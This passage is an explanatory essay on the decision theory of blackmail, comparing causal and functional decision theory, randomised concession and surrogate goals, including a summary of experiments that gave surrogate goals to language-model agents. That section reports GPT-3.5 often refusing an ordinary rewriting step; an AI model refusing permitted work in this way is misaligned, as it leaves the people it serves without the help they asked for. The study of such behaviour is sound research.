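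Ellsberg, who had taken part in the American side of both conflicts, later used the model to explain why American threats succeeded against the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but failed against North Vietnam a few years later. According to Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, the Soviet leaders could withdraw their missiles from Cuba without endangering their regime, and American forces could quickly destroy the missiles if they refused. North Vietnam's leaders had far more at stake in the demands made of them, so they had to be much surer of the punishment before they would consider giving in. They also had less reason to believe that the United States would carry out its ultimate threats. Their critical risk was therefore higher than that of the Soviet leaders and the risk they perceived was lower, and the United States could do little to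 change either.

Later models of extortion also examine the victim's choice after an attack. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020) adds the option of trying to crack the encrypted files. In its model, the victim abandons files worth much less than the ransom, and tries to crack files worth much more before considering payment. Paying at once makes sense only between these extremes, and only if the ransom is not too large. In Bob's terms, a chance of undoing the damage lowers *D*, so he should be willing to run a greater risk by refusing.

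Ellsberg's model of blackmail starts after the threat has been made. The victim considers how likely the threatener is to punish him for refusing, but not whether a different reputation would have kept the threatener away. If Bob is certain that both Alice and Mallory will expose him for refusing, then under this model he should pay them both, however rare threateners like Mallory are.

Choosing between policies means comparing the same ratio, *C*/*D*, with a different probability. With no unconditional harmers, *u* + *re* is the chance that a potential threatener, picked before anyone has written, will end up harming a refuser. When five of the hundred are blind, that chance is 6.9%, below Bob's critical risk of 10%. Once a letter has arrived from someone sure to carry out the threat, the chance is 100%. As a refuser, Bob can expect about seven letters, and each will cost him 90 more than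 if he had paid that one. The policy of refusing still saves him 310 compared with a policy of paying.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that an agent should refuse if refusing makes threats sufficiently less likely, even when a simple calculation favours giving in. With Bob's figures, refusing is the better policy only if his reputation for it deters more than nine in ten of those who would otherwise have threatened him.

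In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) considered a different setting in which incentives might fail to deter an adversary, that of a possible Soviet nuclear attack. He defined the Soviet Union's critical risk as the probability of an American attack at which it would be indifferent between striking and waiting. Even if waiting looked better by American estimates of Soviet interests, he thought some danger remained, partly because Soviet behaviour might be impulsive or erratic, or a subordinate might act without authority. He expected this danger to shrink as striking became less attractive, because Soviet leaders would take more care to prevent accidents and unauthorised attacks. By the same reasoning, some of the threateners counted in *u* may work for people who would control them better if threats were less rewarding.

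The bank teller had little to lose by handing over money that wasn't his, but the bank stood to lose money to anyone who heard that its tellers complied. According to a column republished by InvestSMART, banks responded by installing locks, alarms and other systems that their staff could not override. The column adds that when police arrested the woman at a second robbery, her glass contained tap water. A lock that the teller can't open may deter robbers who know about it beforehand. But if a robber has real acid and doesn't know or care about the lock, the teller can no longer save himself by complying.

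## What do causal and logical decision theories advise against a threatener that never considered the reply?

Suppose Bob gets two blackmail letters, each demanding 10 to keep a different secret. Exposure of either would cost him 100. He knows that Alice wrote one because she predicted he would pay, and that Mallory sent the other to everyone on a list. Each will keep quiet if he pays them and expose his secret if he doesn't. Nobody else will learn how he replied, and he will never get another such letter, so his reply can't build a reputation.

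Under causal decision theory (CDT), Bob should pay both Alice and Mallory. Under functional decision theory (FDT), he should refuse Alice and pay Mallory. The theories agree when Bob knows the threatener is blind, but they sometimes disagree about a letter that could have come from either Alice or Mallory.

### Running both theories on both letters

Yudkowsky and Soares write each theory as a rule for picking the reply *a* with the highest expected value, where *V* is the value of the outcome to Bob:

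CDT: maximise E[*V* | do(act = *a*), letter received]

FDT: maximise E[*V* | do(output of FDT on receiving the letter = *a*)]

The operator "do" sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. Under CDT, Bob takes the arrival of both letters as given and varies only his physical act, so for each letter he compares losing 10 with losing 100.

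Under FDT, he changes the output of his decision procedure, along with any prediction anyone made by working out that output. He doesn't take the letter's arrival as given. He uses the letter only to identify which output to consider, which is his procedure's response to such a letter. If that output is "refuse", Alice will usually have foreseen it and not written. If she wrongly threatens 2% of refusers, he loses 2 on average by refusing and 10 by paying.

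With Mallory, Bob's decision procedure determines only his reply, because Mallory never tried to predict it. When Bob imagines the procedure giving "refuse", the letter still arrives and he still loses 100.

| Bob's expected loss | Alice's letter | Mallory's letter |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT: if he pays** | 10 | 10 |
| **CDT: if he refuses** | 100 | 100 |
| **FDT: if he pays** | 10 | 10 |
| **FDT: if he refuses** | 2 | 100 |

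### What Bob has to know

A CDT agent needs to know whether paying will prevent the harm, not how the threatener decided to make the threat. It therefore pays nothing to someone who will cause the harm either way.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a letter that both CDT and FDT agents would ignore. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she either has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Paying does nothing about termites, so CDT and FDT agents both refuse. An agent who follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, pays because payment would mean that the house was sound.

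An FDT agent needs to know how the threatener decided, but may be unable to find out. If Bob can't tell Alice's letters from Mallory's, he has to choose one reply for both, so he compares *u* + *re* with *C*/*D*, as he would when choosing a policy. He therefore refuses if five of a hundred potential threateners are Mallorys and pays if ten are, while a CDT agent pays in either case.

This can lead Bob, an FDT agent, to refuse a letter that he thinks is probably Mallory's. With five Mallorys in the hundred, a letter that reaches a refuser is about 72% likely to be from a Mallory. Bob would pay if he were sure that it was. He refuses because a procedure that pays this letter would also pay the identical letters that Alices would then send.

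If Mallory signed his letters in a way that no Alice could copy, Bob could pay the Mallorys and refuse the Alices. His total loss to the hundred would fall from 690 to 240. An Alice who could forge the signature would have a strong reason to do so. A CDT agent who had already received a letter would pay nothing to learn who signed it, because he would pay the sum demanded whoever sent it.

### Did Alice really predict him?

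To apply FDT, Bob needs an account of what depends on his decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to derive one from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. So two people could agree on everything Alice did and still disagree about whether Bob should pay her.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that one can predict people without running anything like their decision procedure. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects you to take that box alone and leave a thousand dollars in an open one. FDT agents leave the thousand if the predictor has modelled their reasoning. But she may know only that Scots tend to leave it and the English tend to take it. MacAskill argues that, on the most natural reading of FDT, this is a mere statistical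 correlation, so FDT agents should take both boxes, as CDT agents do.

Similarly, Alice might have written to Bob only because he is a dentist and dentists tend to pay. She is still a responsive threatener, since she would have left him alone if she had expected a refusal. But she formed her expectation without looking at how Bob himself decides, so on this reading FDT tells him to pay. That seems right, because his refusal would not have kept her away, just as it would not have kept Mallory away. Under FDT, then, a threatener's prediction is a reason to refuse only if it depends on how that particular target decides.

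MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates statistics from prediction. In a series of cases, Alice could know Bob's profession, then his temper, then his past dealings with blackmailers, and finally his whole mind. At some point FDT must switch from paying to refusing, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor could matter so much.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. If dependence does come in degrees, then as Alice's model of Bob improves, she threatens him less often if he is a refuser. FDT's advice switches from giving in to refusing at the point where she would threaten a refuser 10% of the time, because Bob then loses 10 on average with either reply. A small change in Alice's accuracy around that point makes only a small difference to his expected loss, but it still determines whether he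 loses 10 or 100 once he has a letter.

It is harder to say whether any fact settles which procedure Alice's picture of Bob is running. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign where ours prints none, and omits it where ours prints one. In his view, whether it performs the same calculation as ours depends only on what people there mean by the sign. Abram Demski, who works on these theories, replied in the comments that other decision theories face such problems too. They don't arise with Mallory, because he made no picture of Bob that would need interpreting.

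### "You are being blackmailed"

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* traces FDT's answer to Alice to the observation that agents who refuse seem to do better, since nobody blackmails them in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares would have an agent refuse even when she knows that the blackmailer wrote to her by mistake, because they think she benefits from being the kind of agent who does this.

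Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the advice to refuse insane. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer will keep it secret. The blackmailer predicts people very reliably but not perfectly, and you are certain never to be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He grants that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but thinks this is irrelevant because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He adds that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

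A reader showed Schwarz a reply by dxu, a LessWrong user, arguing that Bob can't be sure he is the real Bob. Alice imagined Bob reading her letter before she wrote it, so the Bob who is now deciding might be the imagined one, whose answer determines whether the real Bob gets a letter. According to dxu, if he refuses, he is probably the imagined one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice.

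Against Mallory, dxu's reply gives Bob no reason to refuse. Mallory never imagined Bob reading the letter, so the Bob reading it must be the real one.

Another commenter, James, told Schwarz in 2022 that he had misapplied FDT. James argued that if a blackmailer sometimes threatens people unconditionally, an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand, and that the theory can be used to calculate how small. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying the $1, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but maintained that it would recommend refusing a blackmailer who was reliable enough.

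Both are right, but an FDT agent would refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer were extraordinarily reliable. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, a refuser must have less than one chance in 100,000 of being threatened anyway. That includes the chance of a threat from any Mallory who might have sent the same letter, and outside a thought experiment it would be hard to be so sure that a letter didn't come from one. FDT agents would therefore nearly always pay the $1, as Schwarz would. In practice, the theories disagree mainly about larger demands. If the blackmailer asked for $50,000, an FDT agent would refuse as long as a refuser's chance of being threatened anyway was below one half.

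### A bomb in the box

MacAskill generalizes the objection with a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. When an agent is certain about its situation and the outcome of each option, it should take the option that is best for it. Paying Mallory satisfies this principle, but refusing Alice's letter violates it, because Bob knows he will lose 10 if he pays and 100 if he refuses.

MacAskill's example is more extreme than blackmail. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor simulated your choice and put the bomb there only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. She left a note explaining that she had predicted this. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn from your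 choice. MacAskill says that FDT recommends the left-hand box, even though you know you will burn to death. If FDT's output were "left", the simulation would have chosen the left-hand box too, so you would have found no bomb and saved $100.

Demski replied that nobody should state a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it. Here, people who would take the left-hand box burn once in a trillion trillion times, and otherwise they see no bomb and save $100. Demski judges a policy by its expected value before anyone knows what the boxes hold, and by that standard taking the left-hand box is better. He thinks updateless decision theory (UDT), another logical decision theory, expresses this standard more clearly than FDT does.

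Another commenter noticed that the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty box on the left and took it, its choice doesn't show what you would do on seeing a bomb, and UDT also recommends the right-hand box. Bob should likewise ask what Alice based her judgment of him on. If she considered only how he haggles over the price of a car, she may not have predicted his answer to a blackmail letter at all.

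The verdict also depends on being certain that whoever placed the bomb was responding to a prediction. Suppose you value your life at $10 million. FDT would have you pay the $100 if, before you saw the boxes, you thought there was more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone had put a bomb in the left-hand box regardless of what you would choose.

### Before and after the letter

MacAskill objects to judging a choice by what you believed beforehand. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tried both and liked hummus more. Avocado was the better choice by your earlier beliefs, but you should obviously have the hummus.

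Demski answered that the best policy, judged by your beliefs before tasting the sandwiches, is to eat whichever one you turn out to like. This policy already allows for what you learn from tasting them. The best policy often leads to the same choice you would make after updating your beliefs, but he says it doesn't always, and Bomb is one of the exceptions.

In the example of Bob's two letters, suppose Mallory's list includes Bob with probability *m*. Before any letter comes, Bob expects to lose 10*m* to Mallory if his policy is to pay and 100*m* if it is to refuse. Once a letter comes, the expected losses are 10 and 100. Both have been divided by *m*, so the smaller loss is still the one from paying. Paying is therefore better both as a policy chosen beforehand and as an act after the letter arrives.

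Alice is certain to write to Bob if he is a payer, but only 2% likely to if he is a refuser. Before the letter, he expects to lose 10 as a payer and 2 as a refuser. Once it arrives, he stands to lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so refusing is no longer the better option. Bob's policy influenced whether Alice wrote but not whether Mallory did, so he can learn of Mallory's letter in the same way that he learns what he likes to eat.

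Much of the argument about which agents "do better" comes from comparing them at these two times. In the comments on his post, Schwarz proposed testing a theory over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. By that test, CDT does better with Alice's letter. Yudkowsky and Soares would also count the letters that a refuser never receives. Both tests give the same result with Mallory, because he writes to payers and refusers equally often.

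### Binding oneself in advance

A CDT agent would gladly commit to refusing Alice before she investigates him, and Yudkowsky and Soares say he would even pay to do so. Bob should be willing to spend up to 8, his average saving from refusing her, on a device that forces him to refuse. He wouldn't accept a device that forced him to refuse Mallory, even for free. If the device can't tell them apart, it is worth 3.1 per potential threatener when five in a hundred are Mallorys, but has negative value when ten are. A CDT agent choosing a device makes the same calculation that an FDT agent makes after receiving the letter.

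The timing still matters to a CDT agent. Suppose Alice made up her mind about Bob last year and will send her threat tomorrow. A commitment device that Bob buys today can't change what she thought then, so if he follows CDT, he won't buy it, and he will pay her tomorrow. An FDT agent refuses her without any device, since he always acts as he would have bound himself to act.

MacAskill thinks CDT can capture most of what is attractive about FDT if we also use it to judge what sort of person to be. On this view, which he calls *global* CDT, Bob may do best to be someone who refuses blackmail, even though paying is the right act once he has a letter. His refusal would then be an irrational act that results from a rational disposition. With Mallory, however, paying is the right act, and being someone who pays him is also the right disposition.

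Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants instead. For a world like ours, he would design an agent that follows CDT but cares about what happens to others. A CDT agent who is vengeful, or too proud to submit, is also rarely blackmailed. But pride distinguishes less between threateners than FDT does. If giving in hurts Bob's pride as much as losing another 95 would, paying is as bad for him as losing 105, so he refuses both Alice and Mallory. Leaving his pride aside, he loses 90 more each time he refuses Mallory than he would by paying. A designer should give him this kind of pride only where threateners like Mallory are rare, or find a way to make him proud only towards people like Alice.

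The best disposition depends on whom the agent will meet. In Schwarz's variant of Newcomb's problem, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the box only for people who would take both boxes in the original. He thinks this demon is no more far-fetched than the original predictor, and without knowing which we are likelier to meet, we can't say which disposition would serve us better. The equivalent for Bob would be somebody who ruins people because they are known to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in what they call fair problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Bob's encounter with such a person would not be a fair problem, but Mallory's letter is one, and FDT gains nothing over CDT there.

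### Who can exploit a CDT agent?

Yudkowsky and Soares charge that CDT gives blackmailers an incentive to exploit the people who follow it. Against a hundred potential threateners, of whom five are Mallorys, a CDT agent loses 1,000. Someone who could recognise each threatener and refused only the Alices would lose 240. The difference of 760 comes entirely from the ninety-five Alices, at 8 each. The five Mallorys take 50 in total from either agent, so Bob loses nothing extra to them by following CDT, and the charge would fail if all hundred were Mallorys.

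It regains some force when many targets decide the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a vote in which ten people can each spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, nobody votes unless they expect the other nine to. FDT agents all vote, because each knows that the others are reasoning the same way.

Mallory's targets could be in a similar position. He makes a loss if fewer than four hundred of his thousand targets pay. Suppose five hundred would normally pay, more than a hundred of these follow FDT and reason alike, and Mallory estimates how much he will make before he posts anything. When one of the FDT agents considers refusing, she has to imagine all of them refusing, in which case Mallory wouldn't write. So she should refuse, even though her refusal alone would have changed nothing. A CDT agent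 in the same group would pay.

If Mallory counts the money only after the first round, each refuser has to be spared nine further demands to make up for the extra 90 lost in that round. The refusers also have to be right that they reason alike, because one who wrongly thinks a hundred others reason as he does deters nobody.

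## Can a target give way sometimes without inviting threats?

So far Bob has either paid everyone or refused everyone. Refusing everyone deters Alice because she would lose money by writing to him, but she would also lose money if he paid rarely enough. He can therefore pay a blackmailer occasionally without attracting more, and he saves 90 each time that blackmailer is a Mallory.

### Dividing ten dollars

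The idea of giving way sometimes comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers who know that she accepts everything will offer her $1. If she rejects everything below $5, they have a reason to offer $5, but she gets nothing from those who offer less anyway.

Yudkowsky's solution, from a work of fiction, is for the responder to accept a low offer just rarely enough that the proposer would have done better to make a fair one. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he earns slightly less than $5 on average. If he offers $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. The worse the offer, the further below these limits her probability should be, so that a very unfair offer earns the proposer less than a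 mildly unfair one.

The rejections are not meant as revenge. Two people may honestly disagree about what is fair, for instance because one worked harder for the money. Under this rule, they still reach a deal most of the time. A simpler rule would be to accept with a probability equal to the share offered. Proposers would again do best by offering half, but she would reject even a fair offer half the time.

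### A game of Chicken

Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends the rule to threats. Its main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. Samin supposes that the fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average.

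Suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver gets 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average. This is less than the 2 he would expect from the coin toss as long as *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. Samin therefore has the target swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then expects 1.85, so he would have done better to agree to the toss. The target loses 3.97 on average, compared with 100 if he never swerved and 1 if he always did.

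Randomising helps the target a great deal in this game. Suppose responsive drivers foresee his policy and agree to toss a coin unless he always swerves, while blind drivers go straight regardless. Never swerving is better than always swerving only if fewer than about 3% of drivers are blind, whereas swerving 97% of the time is better than always swerving as long as fewer than about half are blind.

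The target can swerve so often because the other driver would lose twenty times as much in a crash as he gains by winning. Alice would lose only half as much by exposing Bob as she hopes to get from him, so he has to refuse her much more often.

### How often can Bob pay?

To be cautious, Bob can assume that writing costs Alice nothing, so that *a* = 0. If he pays with probability *p*, she breaks even when *pC* = (1 − *p*)*k*, and he gives her no reason to write as long as

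*p* < *k*/(*C* + *k*).

With a demand of 10 and a cost of exposure of 5, the limit is one third. (In Chicken the committed driver also gives up the 2 he would have got from the coin toss, which is why the limit there is 102/105 and not 100/105.)

If Bob pays just under a third of the time, he loses 10 on about one in three of Mallory's letters and 100 on the rest. His average loss is about 70, compared with 100 if he always refuses. If the Alices predict him perfectly and there are no unconditional harmers, he loses nothing to anyone else. Paying everyone costs him 10 per potential threatener, so randomising is better if blind threateners make up less than about 14% of the population (70*u* < 10). Always refusing is better than paying everyone only if they make up less than 10%.

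The table shows how these figures change with Alice's cost of exposing him. The demand is always 10 and the damage 100.

| Alice's cost of exposure *k* | Most often Bob can pay | Average loss to a blind threatener | Randomising beats always paying while *u* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 9% | 92 | 11% |
| 5 | 33% | 70 | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 55 | 18% |
| 50 | 83% | 25 | 40% |

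Bob also has to pay large demands less often than small ones. If he paid a third of the time whatever the sum, Alice could ask for 50 and expect to make about 13. He can give in to a demand of 50 at most one time in eleven, but to a demand of 1 up to five times in six.

### Where randomising fails

If carrying out the threat costs the threatener nothing, the limit falls to zero and Bob must again refuse everyone. This is common. Alice may only need to forward an email, and the program that erases disks costs its author nothing more when it does so. If writing the threat still costs Alice 1, Bob can pay up to one time in ten, but he has to be sure that it does.

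Often Bob won't know what a refusal costs Alice, so he can't calculate how often he can safely give in. Samin advises refusing if the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, and otherwise giving in rarely enough to be certain that threats are unprofitable. If Bob knows only that exposure costs Alice between 1 and 5, he has to assume it costs her 1. He can then pay one time in eleven, which reduces his average loss to Mallory only from 100 to 92.

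Randomising also makes it easier for Alice to misjudge him. She actually spends 1 on each approach, so she writes when she thinks he is more than 40% likely to pay. If he never pays, she has to overestimate him by 40 percentage points to make that mistake, but if he pays a third of the time, seven points are enough. If five of a hundred potential threateners are Mallorys and the rest are Alices who wrongly write to a refuser 2% of the time, refusing everyone costs him 690. Paying a third of the time is cheaper only if the Alices' error rate under that policy stays below about 5%. At 10% he would lose 1,015, more than if he paid everyone. Paying only one time in five would leave a margin for error, and he would lose about 566 if the Alices were still wrong 2% of the time.

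It would help if Alice knew exactly how often he pays, but she can learn this only slowly from his record. Even after he has answered ten letters by rolling a die, there is about one chance in five that he has paid five or more of them, and she might conclude that he pays at least half the time. He could announce the policy instead, but a government that said it would roll dice to decide whether to ransom a hostage would struggle to defend that to the hostage's family.

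Bob must also actually refuse when his roll requires it. If he follows CDT, he will pay once the letter has arrived, whatever he rolled, unless he has bound himself beforehand. Samin proposes the policy for agents who follow LDT, but a commenter on his essay recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem to derive such results from a formal version of LDT.

When the letter is from Mallory, refusing achieves nothing, and Bob loses 60 more on average by rolling the die than by paying. Samin would randomise even against a player whose behaviour is visibly fixed, but a Bob who recognised Mallory's letter and cared only about his own losses would do better to pay every time. By randomising, Bob also wastes about 3 on average on each unconditional harmer who asks for money. But he loses 30 less to each Mallory than if he always refused, so randomising is still better than refusing unless such harmers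 are more than nine times as common as Mallorys.

### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

If Bob randomises whether he gives in, his secret still comes out whenever he refuses someone who means the threat. A *surrogate goal* is meant to prevent that by having the target come to care about something that doesn't otherwise matter to him, in the hope that people will threaten that instead. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on conflict between AI systems.

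In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. She may still hand over her money, because she now thinks the sphere would be dreadful. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes the sphere, and she stays alive.

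The Center on Long-Term Risk explains in a research agenda why a threatener would choose the harmless threat. The target has to be as likely to give in to it as to an equally credible harmful one, and it has to be slightly cheaper to carry out. Suppose Alice could burn 4.9 of her own money instead of spending 5 on exposing Bob, and he is equally likely to pay either way. If she threatens to burn the money, she has the same chance of being paid and saves 0.1 whenever he refuses.

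This doesn't help Bob if he always pays. If he always refuses, he no longer loses anything when an Alice threatens him by mistake. With five Mallorys in the hundred, his loss falls from 690 to 500. Refusing is now better than paying until blind threateners make up 10% of the population, up from about 8%.

Bob has to actually care about the burnt money. If he only pretends to, he might be tempted to stop paying once Alice has switched to the harmless threat, and if she expects that, she will go back to threatening exposure. Baumann points out that the result depends on what the threatener believes about the target's goals. Someone who has already adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because nobody can exploit a goal they don't know about. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it. If the threatener thinks the new goal is a ruse, he threatens the original one,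 and the target is no worse off than before.

The surrogate goal should also be one that almost never comes up outside a threat, or the target will waste effort on it. Preventing murder would be a poor surrogate for staying alive, because a death threat would target both. Baumann also suggests caring more about larger spheres, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes threatens to make a bigger sphere rather than adding a death threat.

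He thinks the change should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them more attractive, extortion would increase. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish the target for adopting the goal by harming what she originally cared about. This balance is hard to achieve because platinum may become cheaper and some people can get it more easily than others. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how much more attractive one threat is than the other.

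People can't easily decide to hate platinum spheres. Baumann thinks the idea suits AI systems better, since their designers could include the goal from the start. An agent following UDT might not need a new goal, because it will treat threats about the sphere as seriously as threats to its life if that is the best policy.

### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to language-model agents. They wanted an agent to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would have responded to an ordinary threat against the person it worked for.

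The researchers used GPT-4 to write threat scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 101. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener might, for example, promise to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

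Some models seemed inclined never to give in to a threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Before the test, the researchers therefore told the models that giving in is sometimes rational and that they should ignore threats that would do the user no harm.

The team compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
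- **Fine-tuning:** They trained GPT-3.5 further on examples in which it answered surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three steps:** One prompt asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second prompt has the model rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat. A third asks for a response to the rewritten version.
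- **Three steps with a trained translator:** This works in the same way, but uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step methods, each prompt starts a new conversation, so the model never sees the original surrogate threat when it decides whether to give in. If it did, it might notice that nobody would really get hurt, and refuse more often.

The researchers measured the squared difference between a model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat and its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the two most closely, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning worked better on the model's own answers than on answers from the stronger GPT-4. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

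Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether the methods changed the models' choices when money might burn but nobody was threatening anyone. They wrote 1,216 such scenarios, such as a bush fire that might reach a house full of cash. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned step by step, and by more than 10% when it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect, but the simple prompt considerably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores.

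The researchers fine-tuned these older models in April 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems. The experiments also tested only how the target responds. The scenarios specified the threat, so no threatener had to choose between burning money and doing harm. The results therefore suggest that a designer can give an agent a fairly precise surrogate goal, but not that anyone would threaten that goal.

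### Threateners who don't adapt

Deflection works only if the threatener finds out about the surrogate goal and chooses his threat accordingly. A boulder can't do this, and the program that erases disks will keep erasing them no matter how much Bob says he would hate to see its author burn money. A man who wants to ruin Bob out of anger could learn about the goal, but burning his own money wouldn't satisfy him.

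Mallory is a less clear case. He would write to Bob no matter what reply he expected, but he might still change what he threatens. If he knew that everyone on his list feared burnt money as much as exposure, he could threaten to burn money in his form letter instead, which is cheaper. With five hundred people refusing, he would save 50 per round. He would only need to know what people on his list care about, not predict each person's reply. But he has no reason to rewrite the letter for Bob alone, so a surrogate goal that only Bob has is useless against him.

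If Bob responds to threats of exposure exactly as he did before, he at least loses no more to Mallory than he would have without the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which the target also becomes less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. This gives Alice a further reason to switch, but they warn that it could change the target's behaviour for the worse if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. Bob would then refuse some threateners like Mallory whom he would otherwise have paid.

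Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off however they would originally have bargained. Other kinds require more from the threatener. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), both sides can sign binding agreements before they play. In the paper's version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 if neither swerves. The drivers agree what to do for each combination of "dare" and "swerve", then each writes one of the two words on paper instead of driving. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery that makes them both dare for real only five times in twelve, so each loses 2 on average. With side payments, they can make every other combination better for at least one of them and worse for neither, while keeping the same incentives as in the original game.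 They don't have to agree on who would have won. But both have to sign, and a driver who has already committed to going straight whatever anyone offers won't sign.

AI systems might rule themselves out in this way by committing too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), reports initial tests of whether current models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely prevent such agreements later. It says very limited capacity is holding back this work.

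Bob could also combine a surrogate goal with randomising. The main danger of paying a third of the time was that more Alices would threaten him by mistake. If they threaten only to burn their own money, he loses nothing when he refuses. Even if they make this mistake 10% of the time, his losses from the ninety-five Alices total about 32 instead of 665. His losses from the five Mallorys are still 350.

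## What if a threatener makes itself unresponsive on purpose?

If Bob can tell Mallory's letters from Alice's, he does best to pay the Mallorys and refuse the Alices. With five Mallorys among the hundred potential threateners, he then loses only 240. But if Alice hears that Bob pays people who can't back down when refused, she can become one of them. She writes a program that sends Bob a demand and exposes him unless 10 arrives within a week, and then she destroys the password that would let her stop it. If all ninety-five Alices do this and Bob pays them as well as the Mallorys, he loses 1,000, as much as if he had never refused anybody.

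Alice's program is as blind as Mallory, but Alice made it blind because she expected Bob to pay. Because threateners can create unresponsiveness on purpose like this, it is risky for Bob to be lenient with blind threateners.

### Stones and boulders

Samin advises targets to give in just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable, and to treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. He thinks people will throw fewer stones at a target who responds only to the threat and ignores how the threatener works inside.

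A reader objected that everyone swerves for a real boulder, and that if it is right to swerve for things that can't think, agents gain by looking like them or by never modelling anyone else in detail.

Samin answered that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. LDT agents swerve for a real boulder, as long as swerving doesn't send more boulders their way, but not for one that somebody made to influence them. This holds whether the maker had LDT agents in mind or only expected that some of the agents he might meet would swerve. Samin adds that LDT agents pay their rent, because a landlord evicts people to get a tenant who pays, and nobody gave him that motive in order to extract money from them.

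Another reader mentioned a rock with "$9" painted on it, playing the ultimatum game over $10. It gets $9 from anyone who would rather have a dollar than nothing, so it seems to do better than a clever player. The reply was that if the responder randomises as Samin recommends, the rock gets slightly less than $5 on average. A player then has no reason to turn into such a rock, but if the rock was always there, its demand will still be $9.

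### Where the boulder came from

Samin's reply works for Alice's program. Alice built it because she expected Bob to pay, so she wouldn't have built it to threaten someone known to refuse such programs.

Mallory is harder to classify. He writes because people in general pay, so he is the kind of boulder that Samin says an LDT agent should refuse to swerve for. But he would write to Bob anyway, so Bob's payment doesn't bring him more threats, and by that standard Bob should pay. The two standards lead to the same choice only if enough targets decide as Bob does that their refusals would make Mallory lose money. If Bob is the only LDT agent on the list, refusing just leaves him 90 worse off than paying.

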